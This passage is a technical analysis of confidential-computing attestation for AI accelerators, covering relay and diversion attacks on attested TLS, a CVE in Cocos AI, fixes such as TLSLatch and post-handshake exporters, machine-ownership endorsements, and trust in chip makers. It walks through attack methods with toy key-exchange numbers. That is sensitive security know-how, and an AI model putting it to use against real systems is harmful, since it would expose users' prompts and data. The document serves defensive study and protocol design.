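New firmware can't fix a leaked fused secret, because the attacker can compute any key the chip derives from it, and the chip has no other secret to use. The manufacturer can't overwrite the secret with a new random value either, since fuses change in only one direction. Caliptra's owner-programmed fuses can supply a new secret, but only a few times. NVIDIA describes nothing similar for its GPUs. If an H100's device identity key leaked, NVIDIA would have to revoke the key's certificate. The GPU would then still compute normally but could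 no longer prove its identity.

None of these measures protects data that has already leaked. Secret Network encrypts its users' transactions with keys derived from one shared secret. After an earlier attack extracted that secret in 2022, SGX.Fail warned users that their past transactions might be exposed. Likewise, revoking a GPU's certificate doesn't retrieve model weights that someone has already copied.

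## Can one machine pass off another machine's proof as its own?

An attacker can sometimes pass attestation without stealing a key. In the TEE.fail demonstration, the researchers passed NVIDIA's check by using a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. A valid report shows that some genuine device answered the user's request, but the user may be connected to a different one.

The simplest form of this trick is a relay, in which an impostor sits between the user and a genuine machine:

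| Step | From | To | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Impostor | Nonce 41 |
| 2 | Impostor | Genuine machine | Nonce 41 |
| 3 | Genuine machine | Impostor | Signed report containing 41 |
| 4 | Impostor | User | The same signed report |
| 5 | User | Impostor | The secret prompt |

The manufacturer did certify the signing key, the measurements are correct, and the report contains the right nonce. The nonce guarantees that the report is fresh, because the genuine machine can't have signed 41 before the user chose it. But other machines can pass the report on without changing the nonce, so it doesn't show that the report came from the machine the user is connected to. The signed report has to include something about the connection itself to stop the relay.

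### Attested TLS

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts connections to websites. It starts with a handshake, in which the client and server exchange public numbers called key shares and compute session keys from them, much as the driver and GPU do. The server also signs the handshake with a long-lived private key. A certificate normally ties this key to a name, such as a company's web address. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so the client learns what software the server is running.

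Cocos AI, a platform for confidential computing, is a well-documented example. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe its handshake:

1. The client sends a 64-byte nonce in its opening message.
2. A program in the confidential VM creates a new key pair for this connection.
3. The program hashes the public key together with the nonce. It then requests a CPU report with this hash in the bytes that the VM can set freely.
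4. The program puts the report in a certificate for the new key and sends it to the client.
5. The client recomputes the hash, checks the report, and checks that the server signed the handshake with the new key.

The impostor in the table can still forward the report. But the report now contains the hash of the VM's public key, and the impostor doesn't have the matching private key it needs to sign the handshake.

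Cocos AI uses intra-handshake attestation, in which the report arrives during the handshake. In pre-handshake attestation, the server gets its report before the handshake and may use it for many connections. In post-handshake attestation, the server sends a report once the encrypted connection exists.

### Reaching the wrong machine

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports a formal analysis of two attested TLS protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF draft called TLS-a. In formal analysis, researchers describe a protocol mathematically and a program searches for attacks. The analysis found that both protocols allow diversion, in which an attacker steers the connection to a different server.

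The two protocols send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate. The client therefore doesn't authenticate who the server is, and the measurements don't include the server's hostname, according to slides for a talk at FOSDEM (2026), an open-source conference. Suppose a company runs the same VM image in Frankfurt and Singapore. An attacker who controls the network can send a connection meant for Frankfurt to Singapore, and every check will pass because the software is identical.

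Diversion is more serious when the other machine is open to physical attack. An attacker could run the approved image on their own server, divert the client there, and read the prompt with an interposer on the memory. Sakurai argues that diversion is a threat only in this case, since both machines run approved software. That slightly underrates the threat, because a customer may also have legal reasons to keep data out of Singapore.

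An ordinary certificate alongside the report makes it harder to pass off another machine's proof, because the attacker also needs the private key for the server's name. This helps only if the operator keeps that key away from the host.

### Relaying with a stolen key

A separate analysis concerns an attacker who has obtained the private key that the VM uses to sign its handshake. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, list seven bindings, meaning seven choices of what to include in the report to tie it to the connection:

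| What the report includes | Where it is used |
|---|---|
| 1. Client's TLS nonce | None listed |
| 2. Client's attestation nonce | None listed |
| 3. Early exporter | None listed |
| 4. Server's public key | None listed |
| 5. Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
| 6. Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Meta's updated design, a Confidential Computing Consortium project |
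| 7. Attestation nonce, early exporter and server's public key | An earlier version of TLS-a |

The early exporter is a value that both sides can compute near the start of the handshake. In an ordinary handshake, it depends only on the client's opening message, so an eavesdropper can compute it too. None of the seven bindings includes the secret that the client and server later share, and none stopped a relay in the analysis.

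We can see why from the small numbers in the earlier key exchange. Both sides use the public numbers 5 and 23. The client's secret is 3, so it sends 5³ mod 23 = 10.

1. The attacker forwards the client's nonce to the genuine VM and gets back a report that covers the nonce and the VM's public key.
2. The attacker chooses a secret of their own, 7, and sends the client 5⁷ mod 23 = 17 as the server's key share. They sign the handshake with the VM's stolen private key.
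3. The client checks the report and the signature. Both are correct, so it computes the session key, 17³ mod 23 = 14.
4. The attacker computes 10⁷ mod 23 = 14 and can read everything the client sends.

The attacker can pass the prompt to the genuine VM over a second connection and return the real answer, so the client notices nothing.

This attack is harder than the example suggests, because Cocos AI creates a new key for every connection and the attacker has to extract it while the client is waiting for the handshake to finish. TEE.fail needed about 15 minutes to extract Intel's attestation key. But an attacker who can predict a key doesn't have to extract it. Sardar and colleagues point to a flaw in some of AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return poor random numbers while signalling success. They don't show that this flaw compromised any attested TLS system.

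The procedure CENSUS used on Google Cloud has the same weakness, because it also depends on the VM certificate's private key staying inside the VM.

### What CVE-2026-33697 covers

News reports have tended to merge the two attacks. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* discusses diversion and the seven bindings as if they were one finding. CVE-2026-33697, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, covers only the relay with a stolen key, and only in one product. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 and a severity of 7.5 out of 10. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the attacker must first extract the TLS key, for example through physical access or a side channel.

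Sardar and colleagues reported the flaw in October 2025, and the entry appeared in March 2026, when there was still no patch. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) later records the affected range as ending before version 0.9.0. The other developers responded over the summer:

- The Confidential Computing Consortium project was declared vulnerable on 17 July and archived five days later. The authors of TLS-a withdrew their draft the next day.
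- Edgeless Systems, which makes Contrast, published an advisory on 29 July, with a severity of 7.4.
- Privasys archived its intra-handshake code on 4 September and moved to post-handshake attestation.

In September, Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Private Processing as vulnerable. Private Processing is Meta's system for handling AI requests from WhatsApp users. Meta revised its description of the design, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), on 20 October 2026, so the September verdict may be out of date.

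Meta had already fixed a simpler flaw. The security company Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and found that its reports contained no timestamp or random value from the client (a nonce). According to *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026), an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and TLS keys and replayed them indefinitely. Including a nonce in each report prevents this. Miladinovic and colleagues note that the audit missed the relay attack, and they take this as an argument for formal analysis.

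Formal analysis of a protocol doesn't catch coding errors, however. In August, Cocos AI disclosed that its client could accept an AMD report with an empty hash field. An attacker who could get such a report would apparently not need a stolen key. Cocos AI's advisory gives the flaw a severity of 9.1.

Sardar and colleagues compare the relay's score of 7.5 with the lower scores of hardware attacks and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for this because TEE.fail, the kind of attack that could supply the stolen key, has no score. Intel and AMD don't score it because they treat physical attacks as out of scope.

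### Which attack does a stronger binding stop?

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the researchers broke one way of building a connection, not remote attestation itself. Van Lare works for Anjuna, a confidential computing software vendor, and recommends its approach of checking each VM first, giving a shared secret only to those that pass, and using that secret to set up the connection.

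Van Lare is right that the hardware's signatures held up, but the proposed fix is weaker than it sounds. It relies on an impostor failing attestation and so never receiving the shared secret. In a diversion attack, the other machine is a genuine TEE running approved software, so it would pass and receive the secret unless someone also checked whose machine it was. An attacker who can extract a TLS key from a VM could probably extract the shared secret as well, and the secret may stay useful for longer than the key.

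A more direct fix is to tie the report to the key exchange of the current connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called TLSLatch. A program in the VM watches outgoing traffic, records the server's key share, and confirms that the share belongs to a live connection on that VM. The program then requests a CPU report containing a hash of the share. After its opening message, the client sends nothing more until it has checked that the report matches the share it received.

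In the example, the genuine VM's secret is 8 and its key share is 5⁸ mod 23 = 16. The attacker sent the client 17, so a report that covers 16 doesn't match. If the attacker forwards 16 instead, the report matches, but the session key is now 16³ mod 23 = 2. To compute that key, the attacker needs either the client's secret, 3, or the VM's secret, 8, and can't get either from the stolen signing key.

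Whether a binding stops "relay attacks" therefore depends on what the attacker has:

| What the attacker has | Report covers a nonce and the server's public key | Report covers the current key share |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the network | Stopped | Stopped |
| The VM's stolen signing key | Succeeds | Stopped |
| The VM's secret for the current key exchange | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Their own server, running approved software, whose memory they can read | Succeeds if they also pass any check of the server's name | Succeeds if they also pass any check of the server's name |

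When Sardar and colleagues call intra-handshake attestation broken, they mean mainly the second row, which is also where TLSLatch helps. TLSLatch's binding isn't among the seven they tested, but they argue that a binding needs a shared secret to prevent relays, and a key share is public. The argument for TLSLatch avoids this objection by assuming that the VM generated the share and keeps the matching secret private. Gu, Chen and colleagues prove their claim by hand under that assumption, so a user has to trust the VM's operating system, TLS software and traffic-watching program to make the assumption hold.

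TLSLatch adds little delay to an ordinary connection. On a server with a Hygon processor, a Chinese chip that supports confidential VMs, it added 2.9 to 5.8 milliseconds to a 1-kilobyte request. A 64-megabyte transfer took at most 4.6% longer, because TLSLatch does nothing after the check. But the CPU takes about 3.4 milliseconds to generate each report, which limited the server to about 270 new connections a second. A batch mode that checks many connections with one report handled about 2,900 a second, but the oldest connection in each batch waited more than four seconds on average to be confirmed, and by then the client may already have sent its secrets to an impostor.

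### The IETF's drafts

The IETF has set up a working group, SEAT, to standardise attested TLS. According to Sardar (2026), who argued for creating it, SEAT is the first IETF group whose charter includes formal analysis. The group's participants disagree about when the report should arrive.

The draft *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS)* keeps attestation inside the handshake and adds a way to repeat it later. Sardar and colleagues object that its binding still contains no shared secret. They concede that the later attestation may prevent relays, but say that the attestation in the handshake then adds needless complexity. They say another draft, FACTS, has the same kind of vulnerability.

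Another draft, *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, moves attestation after the handshake, when each side can compute an exporter, a value derived from the connection's secrets. The VM can put this value in its report. In the relay example, the client and the attacker share the number 14. If the attacker uses the same secret, 7, to connect to the genuine VM, the attacker and the VM share 17⁸ mod 23 = 18. The VM's report would then contain an exporter derived from 18, but the client would expect one derived from 14, so the check would fail even though the attacker has the signing key.

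Sardar and colleagues recommend this approach, and it looks like the better basis for a standard. A VM that runs for weeks needs repeated attestation, so its software has to support reports after the handshake anyway. The drawback, as Miladinovic and colleagues note, is that data could flow before attestation finishes, so the client's software must hold back prompts and keys until then. All of these documents are Internet-Drafts, which the IETF treats as work in progress.

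### Whose machine is it?

No way of binding the report to the connection helps against the attacker in the table's last row, who owns the server and can read its memory, because both the report and the connection to the machine that produced it are genuine. The client has to find out who controls that machine.

Ordinary attestation often doesn't show which machine a proof came from. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential VMs, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that anyone can run it on an Intel server in a basement. The resulting report looks just like one from Google's data centre, because Google doesn't sign anything that ties the processor to its data centre. The paper reported in June 2026 that Google was working on such a link. Microsoft's Azure already provides one, through a certificate for a virtual TPM.

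Five schemes fill this gap in different ways:

| Scheme | Who signs | Which identifier it uses | Against an insider with physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | A signing key that belongs to the provider | No protection |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) | The machine's owner | Intel's Platform Instance ID | No protection, but a factory reset invalidates old endorsements |
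| Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) | The infrastructure provider, alongside the CPU maker | The key of a TPM, linked to the VM's report | No protection |
| Proof of Cloud | Several organisations jointly | The CPU's ID and its verified location | An inspection at registration, but no continuous monitoring yet |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages machines | The CPU's ID | No protection, but the organisation can revoke the machine itself |

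**VLEK.** AMD keeps a secret seed for each registered cloud provider and derives signing keys from it. The provider requests a key for a particular machine, which then signs reports with that key instead of the chip's own. A client can see from the certificate which provider runs the machine. VLEK works only with AMD's confidential VMs, and Sakurai doubts that AMD intends it for organisations other than cloud providers.

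With **POE**, the owner collects each machine's Platform Instance ID and signs a statement of ownership that includes it. Intel also puts this ID in the certificate for the machine's attestation key, and the client checks that the two match. A small hosting company could therefore endorse its servers on the same terms as Google. The June review said Intel hadn't shipped its tools for POE, but Sakurai's later account says Intel now distributes POE with its attestation software. POE covers only Intel's processors.

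**DCEA**, described in *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, 2025), links the VM's report to evidence from a TPM that the infrastructure provider vouches for. It cross-checks measurements that appear in both to prevent a mix-and-match attack, in which a host combines a VM report from one machine with TPM evidence from another. DCEA is meant to work even if the host's software is malicious, but it's slow. According to Sakurai, a signed statement takes about 300 milliseconds from a virtual TPM and 550 from a physical one.

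**Proof of Cloud** is also the name of an alliance that keeps a joint register of CPUs and their locations. Members verify a machine, for example by visiting it, and a majority must approve each entry. The register doesn't depend on the owner's word alone, but inspecting every CPU in person is hard to do at scale. In June 2026, this human inspection was the only method in operation. The alliance plans to add DCEA and then continuous monitoring.

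In Sakurai's design, TEE Anchor, an organisation issues a certificate for each CPU's permanent ID. The client performs normal attestation, then compares the ID in the attestation report or the manufacturer's certificate with the one in the organisation's certificate. This added 5.2 milliseconds per check for Intel TDX and 5.5 for SGX. The design also covers AMD's and Arm's confidential VMs, although Sakurai could test the Arm version only in an emulator.

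The IDs stop an attacker who steals a key from their own server, because Intel's certificate ties that key to a machine that isn't on the list. But an insider at the endorsed site could attach an interposer to a listed server, extract its key, and use it elsewhere to sign false reports that match the owner's endorsement. The insider may not need long with the server. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes an interposer costing under $200 that let researchers forge Intel TDX attestation after brief physical access, provided that they also controlled the server's software.

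Endorsements therefore narrow the group of people who could carry out a physical attack from anyone who can buy a server to those who can enter a known building. That is a large improvement for an open network, but a small one for a customer whose main worry is the cloud provider.

Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor also counters the relay with a stolen TLS key, because stealing the key takes physical access. Sakurai excludes software flaws from this argument, reasoning that attestation can detect known ones and that unknown ones defeat the TEE anyway. But Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports an attack using such a flaw, disclosed in April 2026, that let a malicious host read a confidential VM's memory without physical access to the server. AMD has released firmware updates, but until a flaw like this becomes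 known, an endorsed machine could leak its TLS keys to a remote attacker. A careful client should therefore check both the owner and the binding to the connection.

### Tying a GPU to one confidential VM

An attacker can also fake the link between a GPU and the rest of the machine, because the GPU's report doesn't identify the CPU or the VM. The GPU signs any nonce it receives, so a dishonest host can forward the VM's nonce to a GPU anywhere.

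Some systems combine the two reports. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that rents out other people's GPU servers. Each VM gets NVIDIA's report on its GPUs, adds details of the machine, and includes the result, presumably as a hash because only 64 bytes are free, in its Intel report. The VM repeats this about every 72 minutes. Asad and colleagues' C8s platform likewise includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report for each server.

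This helps only if the CPU's report is trustworthy. In that case, the signature shows that approved software in the VM received that GPU report, and nobody can substitute another one on the way to the client. TEE.fail showed that the CPU's report can be forged, and an attacker who forges it could also put the hash of a borrowed GPU report inside it.

A stronger binding would need the GPU to sign something about the VM as well. The GPU and the driver already agree on session keys when they start. The GPU could include a hash of that exchange in its attestation report, and the VM could include the same hash in the CPU's report. A report borrowed from a GPU serving another VM would then have the wrong hash. An attacker with a forged CPU report could still rent a GPU, set up a session with it directly and get a matching report, so the binding would make the attack more expensive without ruling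 it out.

To rule out a borrowed GPU, the client also needs to know which chips belong in the same server. The owner could sign a certificate listing the CPU's ID and the identity keys of the server's GPUs, and issue a new one whenever a technician replaced a part. An honest owner would not have listed the CPU and the borrowed GPU from the TEE.fail demonstration on the same certificate. An insider could still get past this check by extracting the CPU key from a listed server and using reports from that server's own GPUs.

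None of the products or schemes described here provides either kind of binding. POE and TEE Anchor endorse only the CPU, and the combined reports rely on the VM to vouch for the GPU.

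## Whose word does the proof rest on?

Suppose a company rents an H100 and every check passes. The GPU's evidence is valid, the CPU's report is correct, and both come from the machine that the company is connected to. The company still relies on several things that it can't check for itself:

| What the company assumes | Whom it trusts for this |
|---|---|
| The chip's design has no serious flaw or deliberate back door | NVIDIA |
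| Nobody copied the chip's secret at the factory | NVIDIA and its manufacturers |
| The root key and the authorities below it certify only genuine chips | NVIDIA |
| The firmware-signing key signs only sound firmware | NVIDIA |
| The reference values describe sound firmware and safe settings | NVIDIA |
| The revocation service learns of stolen keys and reports them honestly | NVIDIA |

NVIDIA describes attestation as independent confirmation that a system is authentic. The confirmation is independent of the cloud provider but not of NVIDIA, which runs the remote verifier, the reference-value service and the revocation service. Even if the verifier runs elsewhere, NVIDIA still supplies the reference values. NVIDIA also sets the terms of access to its own verifier. Intel warns its customers that without an NVIDIA access key, their requests may be limited and the verifier isn't guaranteed to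 be available.

The company has to make similar assumptions about the CPU maker. It usually has to trust the cloud provider too, because the provider often supplies the confidential VM's early firmware. According to ANSSI, no cloud provider yet lets customers audit the whole start-up chain of its confidential VMs.

### What each key would let someone do

Consider an attacker who controls a server and wants to read the prompts that customers send to its GPU.

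An attacker with NVIDIA's root key could create a key pair on a laptop and certify it as an H100's. They could then attach an emulated GPU to a genuine confidential VM. The emulator would sign a report with the correct hashes, agree on session keys with the driver, and receive the prompts. The CPU's report would also pass, because the software in the VM is unaltered. A single factory authority's key would work equally well, and it is more exposed than a root key because the factory needs it to certify new chips.

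The firmware-signing key alone is less useful to an attacker. The GPU would start the attacker's firmware, but the firmware's hash wouldn't match NVIDIA's reference value, so attestation would fail. A possible exception is firmware for the processor that uses the device identity key, because that firmware might be able to sign a false report.

An attacker who stole the key that signs reference values could approve any hash. But the GPU starts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so the attacker could at most approve unsafe settings or an old release that NVIDIA had withdrawn. An attacker who also had the firmware-signing key could run malicious firmware on a real GPU and pass every check. Keeping signing keys separate therefore helps. NVIDIA has a separate root for the reference values of its networking products, so someone who stole the root key for device identities couldn't forge those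 values.

Someone who controlled the revocation service could keep a stolen identity in use by reporting its certificate as "good". They could also report a sound GPU's certificate as revoked, and careful relying parties would then refuse to use that GPU.

How someone could misuse these keys also depends on whether they have a copy of the key, work at NVIDIA, or can order NVIDIA to sign:

| Key | Thief with a copy | Insider at NVIDIA | Court order |
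|---|---|---|---|
| Root or factory authority | Can invent any number of GPUs until verifiers reject the key | Can certify a few false keys among many real ones | Could require a certificate for one fake GPU |
| Firmware signing | Can start altered firmware, which then normally fails attestation | Can hide a back door in an official release, which then passes | Could require a special release for one cloud provider |
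| Reference values | Can approve unsafe settings or withdrawn releases | Can do the same through NVIDIA's own service | Could require approval of the special release |
| Revocation | Can hide the revocation of a stolen identity | Can leave a known theft unreported | Could require NVIDIA to revoke a sanctioned company's GPUs |

The court orders in this table are hypothetical, and a court might refuse them. A partial precedent dates from 2016, when a US judge ordered Apple to write and sign special software to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. Higher courts therefore never decided whether a company must sign software that weakens its own product.

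### The case for trusting the manufacturer

With confidential computing, a customer mainly has to trust the companies that made the chips, rather than everyone who can administer the server. *Confidential computing* (2025), a brief from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, accepts that this creates a new dependency but still recommends the technology for security-critical applications wherever it is feasible and affordable.

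A manufacturer such as NVIDIA could certify a fake GPU, but it couldn't read a customer's prompts unless someone connected that GPU to the customer's VM. The cloud provider could connect it but couldn't sign its certificate, so the two would have to collude. NCSC considers this extremely difficult to do, let alone keep secret. This argument doesn't apply when one company both makes the chip and runs the cloud, as Google does with its TPUs.

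*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Dionna Glaze, who pushed for firmware transparency at Google before moving to Apple. Glaze argues that no company would order its staff to steal from customers, because "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business". Glaze thinks the real purpose of confidential computing is to make it too expensive to force a cloud provider to disclose customers' data.

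The reputation argument is convincing for large-scale abuse, which would involve many people and affect many customers. It is weaker for a forged certificate used once against one customer. The certificate would pass every check, so the customer would have no reason to complain, and only a few employees might know about it. If they acted under a secret order, speaking out might also be illegal.

### Closed firmware and unexplained hashes

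When a measurement matches its reference value, the customer learns that the GPU is running the firmware NVIDIA approved, but not what that firmware does. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) makes the general point that attestation can't guarantee the absence of flaws or back doors.

NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver and its attestation tools. But Gu and colleagues found that most of the parts that matter for confidential computing remain closed, because they are either inside the GPU or released only as compiled programs. They had to turn to NVIDIA's patents for details, which were hard to interpret because the company had worded them to cover many possible designs.

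Outsiders can't reproduce the reference values either. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user asks how to reproduce the measurements without querying the GPU. The reply explains which firmware the measurements cover but doesn't give a method. A customer can confirm that NVIDIA signed a hash but can't compute it from reviewed source code.

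### Compelled disclosure

A government can sometimes make a company hand over data or help with surveillance, and forbid it to tell its customers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives the example of national security letters, US government demands for records that can come with a gag order. The US issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The post suggests that such letters could make the cloud provider intercept a customer's traffic and the CPU maker hand over the processor's keys. The two together would defeat the protection.

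The post's author calls the second half of this scenario speculative, and it has two weaknesses. It assumes Intel and AMD keep their processors' root keys, which is true of one of Intel's SGX keys but unproven for the rest. US law also limits national security letters to certain kinds of records, such as phone-billing and financial details, so they seem a poor tool for obtaining a signing key.

Another US law may reach further. The technology news site Techzine argues that the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024 extended US surveillance law to hardware makers, so that secret orders could compel Intel and AMD to cooperate with intelligence agencies. If so, the law presumably covers NVIDIA too. Techzine describes access through the Management Engine, a separate processor that runs beneath the operating system, not through the attestation keys. The law's two-year term ended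 on 20 April 2026, and Congress extended it by 45 days while it debated reforms, so the risk can change whenever Congress renews or amends the law.

Generating device secrets inside the chip is a good defence against demands for copies, because the manufacturer never has the secrets. It doesn't help against an order to sign something new, because the manufacturer must keep its root and firmware-signing keys to stay in business.

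### European doubts about sovereignty

These powers matter most to customers who don't want to depend on another country's companies and courts. ANSSI defines a class of attacker that includes the manufacturer, its suppliers, and anyone powerful enough to coerce them. It notes that confidential computing explicitly doesn't protect against this class.

ANSSI therefore concludes that the technology isn't enough to meet the requirements on protection from non-European law in section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, France's security standard for cloud services. ANSSI also notes that Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating security products, has no protection profile for this kind of remote execution, so independent laboratories have no agreed set of requirements to test a manufacturer's product against. ANSSI still advises cloud customers to turn on confidential VMs as an extra layer of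 defence. It tells customers who think their provider may be hostile to choose another provider or use dedicated machines in a building they control.

SC Media reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has also questioned whether confidential computing can provide digital sovereignty. In slides for an IETF meeting, Sardar (2026) called European sovereignty "broken" because it depends on trusting chip makers outside Europe.

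The Swiss brief, in contrast, says the technology makes a valuable contribution to digital sovereignty. The two agencies are mostly answering different questions. The technology gives protection to a Swiss hospital worried about a cloud provider's staff, but much less to a French ministry worried about a US court order, because the cloud provider and the chip makers may all be subject to that court.

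### Which remedies remove which assumptions?

**Open designs.** CHIPS Alliance publishes Caliptra's circuit code and firmware, so outsiders can look for flaws in the part of the chip that protects its identity. If NVIDIA used Caliptra in a GPU, customers would no longer have to take that part of the design on trust. They would still have to trust the rest of the GPU, which is far larger. They would also have to trust the factory to build the published design, a step that the CHIPS Alliance specification doesn't cover. The Trustless TEE Initiative hopes to address this with open chips and a non-destructive way to inspect them, but the signing component alone is a four-year programme.

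Firmware is reproducible if anyone who compiles its published source code gets the same file, and therefore the same hash. An outside expert could then review the source, compile it, and compare its hash with the GPU's measurement. The customer would depend much less on NVIDIA's reference values or on its care in signing firmware, because a secretly altered release would have a different hash. The customer would still have to trust the chip's design, the factory, the root key and the revocation service.

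A comparison by Sardar (2025) lists AWS's VM firmware as open source and independently reproducible, but not Microsoft's or Google's. Google instead offers customers a signed endorsement of its firmware, as described in Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware*.

Reproducible firmware would also be insufficient on Google's machines if the host can add code that nobody measures. The host supplies ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system and may contain small programs for it to run. In an attack called BadAML, a malicious host uses these programs to read and change a confidential VM's private memory. Google doesn't publish signed reference values for the tables, so a customer can't tell whether the host has altered them.

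NVIDIA could record every firmware release and set of reference values in a public log from which nobody can delete entries unnoticed. Verifiers would reject anything missing from the log. NVIDIA could still sign a special release for one customer, but anyone could see that it existed. Apple already publishes the production software for its Private Cloud Compute servers in such a log, and an iPhone won't send data to one of those servers unless the server is running logged software.

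A log doesn't remove any of the assumptions, but it makes misuse of the signing keys easier to detect. It is less useful for device certificates. Suppose NVIDIA makes 1,000,000 GPUs and the log contains 1,000,001 certificates. An outsider doesn't know how many GPUs NVIDIA made, so they can't tell that there is an extra certificate.

**Independent attestation.** DigiCert, which issues website certificates, announced in June that it would act as a neutral third-party root of trust for computing environments on Google Cloud (DigiCert 2026). This could reduce how much a customer has to trust Google. But DigiCert describes its service as complementing the provider's attestation, and doesn't mention GPUs or the chip makers' keys in its announcement. A third party that starts from NVIDIA's signature can't detect that NVIDIA certified a fake GPU, so the service removes none of the six assumptions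 in the first table. Google Cloud had earlier added Intel's verifier for customers who wanted a company other than the infrastructure provider to do the checks, although on machines with Intel processors this means Intel vouches for its own chips.

**Proofs from several vendors.** Even when a proof requires evidence from both Intel and NVIDIA, a failure at either company can expose the data, because each vouches for a different part of the machine. An attacker can succeed by forging only the GPU's certificate or, as TEE.fail showed, only the CPU's report.

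Suppose each company independently has a 1% chance of a serious key compromise in a given year. The chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. If both companies instead had to certify the same chip, an attacker would need to compromise both, and the chance would be 0.01² = 0.01%. The 0.01% figure is too low if one government can compel both companies.

A customer who needs correct answers but not secrecy can run the same job on machines from different vendors and compare the results. One correct result is enough to expose a false one. If the data is secret, however, each extra machine is another place it can leak from. Splitting the data so that no machine has all of it avoids this, but slows the computation and adds network traffic. Fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, would remove the need to trust the hardware with secrets. NCSC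 expects it to be the long-term solution but considers it too inefficient for general use today.

### Can attestation work against the chip's owner?

A cloud provider that owns an H100 can't make it sign a false statement about its firmware. This protects the renter, but it can also restrict an owner who uses the GPU themselves. A software company could refuse to serve any machine with a modified driver, even if the owner had modified it to fix a bug. If enough companies did this, owners who exercised their right to change their software would lose access to useful services.

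Critics made this objection to PCs with Trusted Platform Modules in the early 2000s. The free-software campaigner Richard Stallman called the technology "treacherous computing", and the cryptographer Ross Anderson warned that whoever controlled its infrastructure would gain enormous power. NVIDIA has some of this power over its GPUs, because it can revoke a driver or VBIOS release that an owner would prefer to keep.

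Some critics proposed an owner override, which would let an owner who is physically present make the machine report that it is running any software they choose. The industry group behind the Trusted Platform Module refused to add it. That refusal is easy to defend for rented accelerators, because the owner is the cloud provider, which could use an override to tell customers that a GPU with altered firmware was sound.

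A more workable reply is to let owners issue their own certificates. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops data-centre hardware, has a draft specification for this, with contributors from AMD, Broadcom, Google and NVIDIA. It works roughly as follows:

1. When a device arrives, the owner sends it a nonce and asks for one of its public keys.
2. The device returns the public key and the nonce, signed with a key that the manufacturer's certificate already covers. The extra signature shows that the public key came from that device.
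3. The owner signs a certificate for the public key under the owner's own root and installs it in the device.
4. From then on, the owner's verifiers require a certificate chain that leads to the owner's root.

The owner needs to trust the manufacturer's certificates only when the device joins. Someone who steals the manufacturer's root key a year later can certify fake GPUs, but these won't have the owner's certificate. The owner can also revoke a device without waiting for the manufacturer. But the owner's certificate doesn't make the chip's design or firmware more trustworthy.

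A renter gains little if only the cloud provider has issued a certificate, since the provider is the party the renter distrusts. The draft therefore allows a device to hold certificates from several parties. A renter could certify a key that depends on the owner's configuration and the first changeable firmware. If the provider changed either, the device would derive a different key and the renter's certificate would stop working. It would work again if the provider reversed the change, so the renter needs a separate way to revoke it permanently.

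The draft is far from complete, with placeholders in its sections on installing certificates and on confidential computing, and it leaves revocation to other standards. Support in NVIDIA's products is mixed. According to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates*, customers can install their own certificate chains on that network card. But the security chips in NVIDIA's switch trays and the company's GPU verifier accept only NVIDIA's certificates.

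Owner-issued certificates make the owner less dependent on the manufacturer, but they don't fully resolve the original objection. A software company can still require NVIDIA's certificate and an approved driver, and an owner who doesn't accept those terms can't use the software.

### Can others track the chip?

An identity key that never changes also makes the chip recognisable for its lifetime. In the privacy notice for its remote verifier, NVIDIA says that it collects IP addresses and the certificates that uniquely identify each GPU. It says it uses this data to run the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting, and deletes it when it is no longer needed, but it doesn't give a fixed period.

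A local verifier sends NVIDIA less information, but its revocation queries still have to identify the certificate it is checking. NVIDIA's revocation service can therefore learn which GPU someone is checking and from which IP address. A cache on the customer's premises makes these queries less frequent. Companies that receive attestation results can also track GPUs, because Intel's sample token contains a permanent identifier for each one. Two services that compared tokens could find out that they had used the same GPU.

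Attestation records are less intrusive than phone tracking, because a data-centre GPU rarely belongs to one person and may serve thousands. But the records could show a competitor or a government how many GPUs a company has, roughly where they are, and when it restarts them.

Direct anonymous attestation would hide which GPU is answering. In its simplest form, a dishonest provider could rent someone eight GPUs and have one GPU answer eight times. Some versions prevent this by giving each verifier a different pseudonym for the chip. A verifier can then count separate GPUs, but two verifiers can't match their records.

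A trusted intermediary could instead check the GPU's real certificate and issue the customer a new one without the identifier. This is simpler and works with existing GPUs, but the intermediary still learns which GPU each customer uses.

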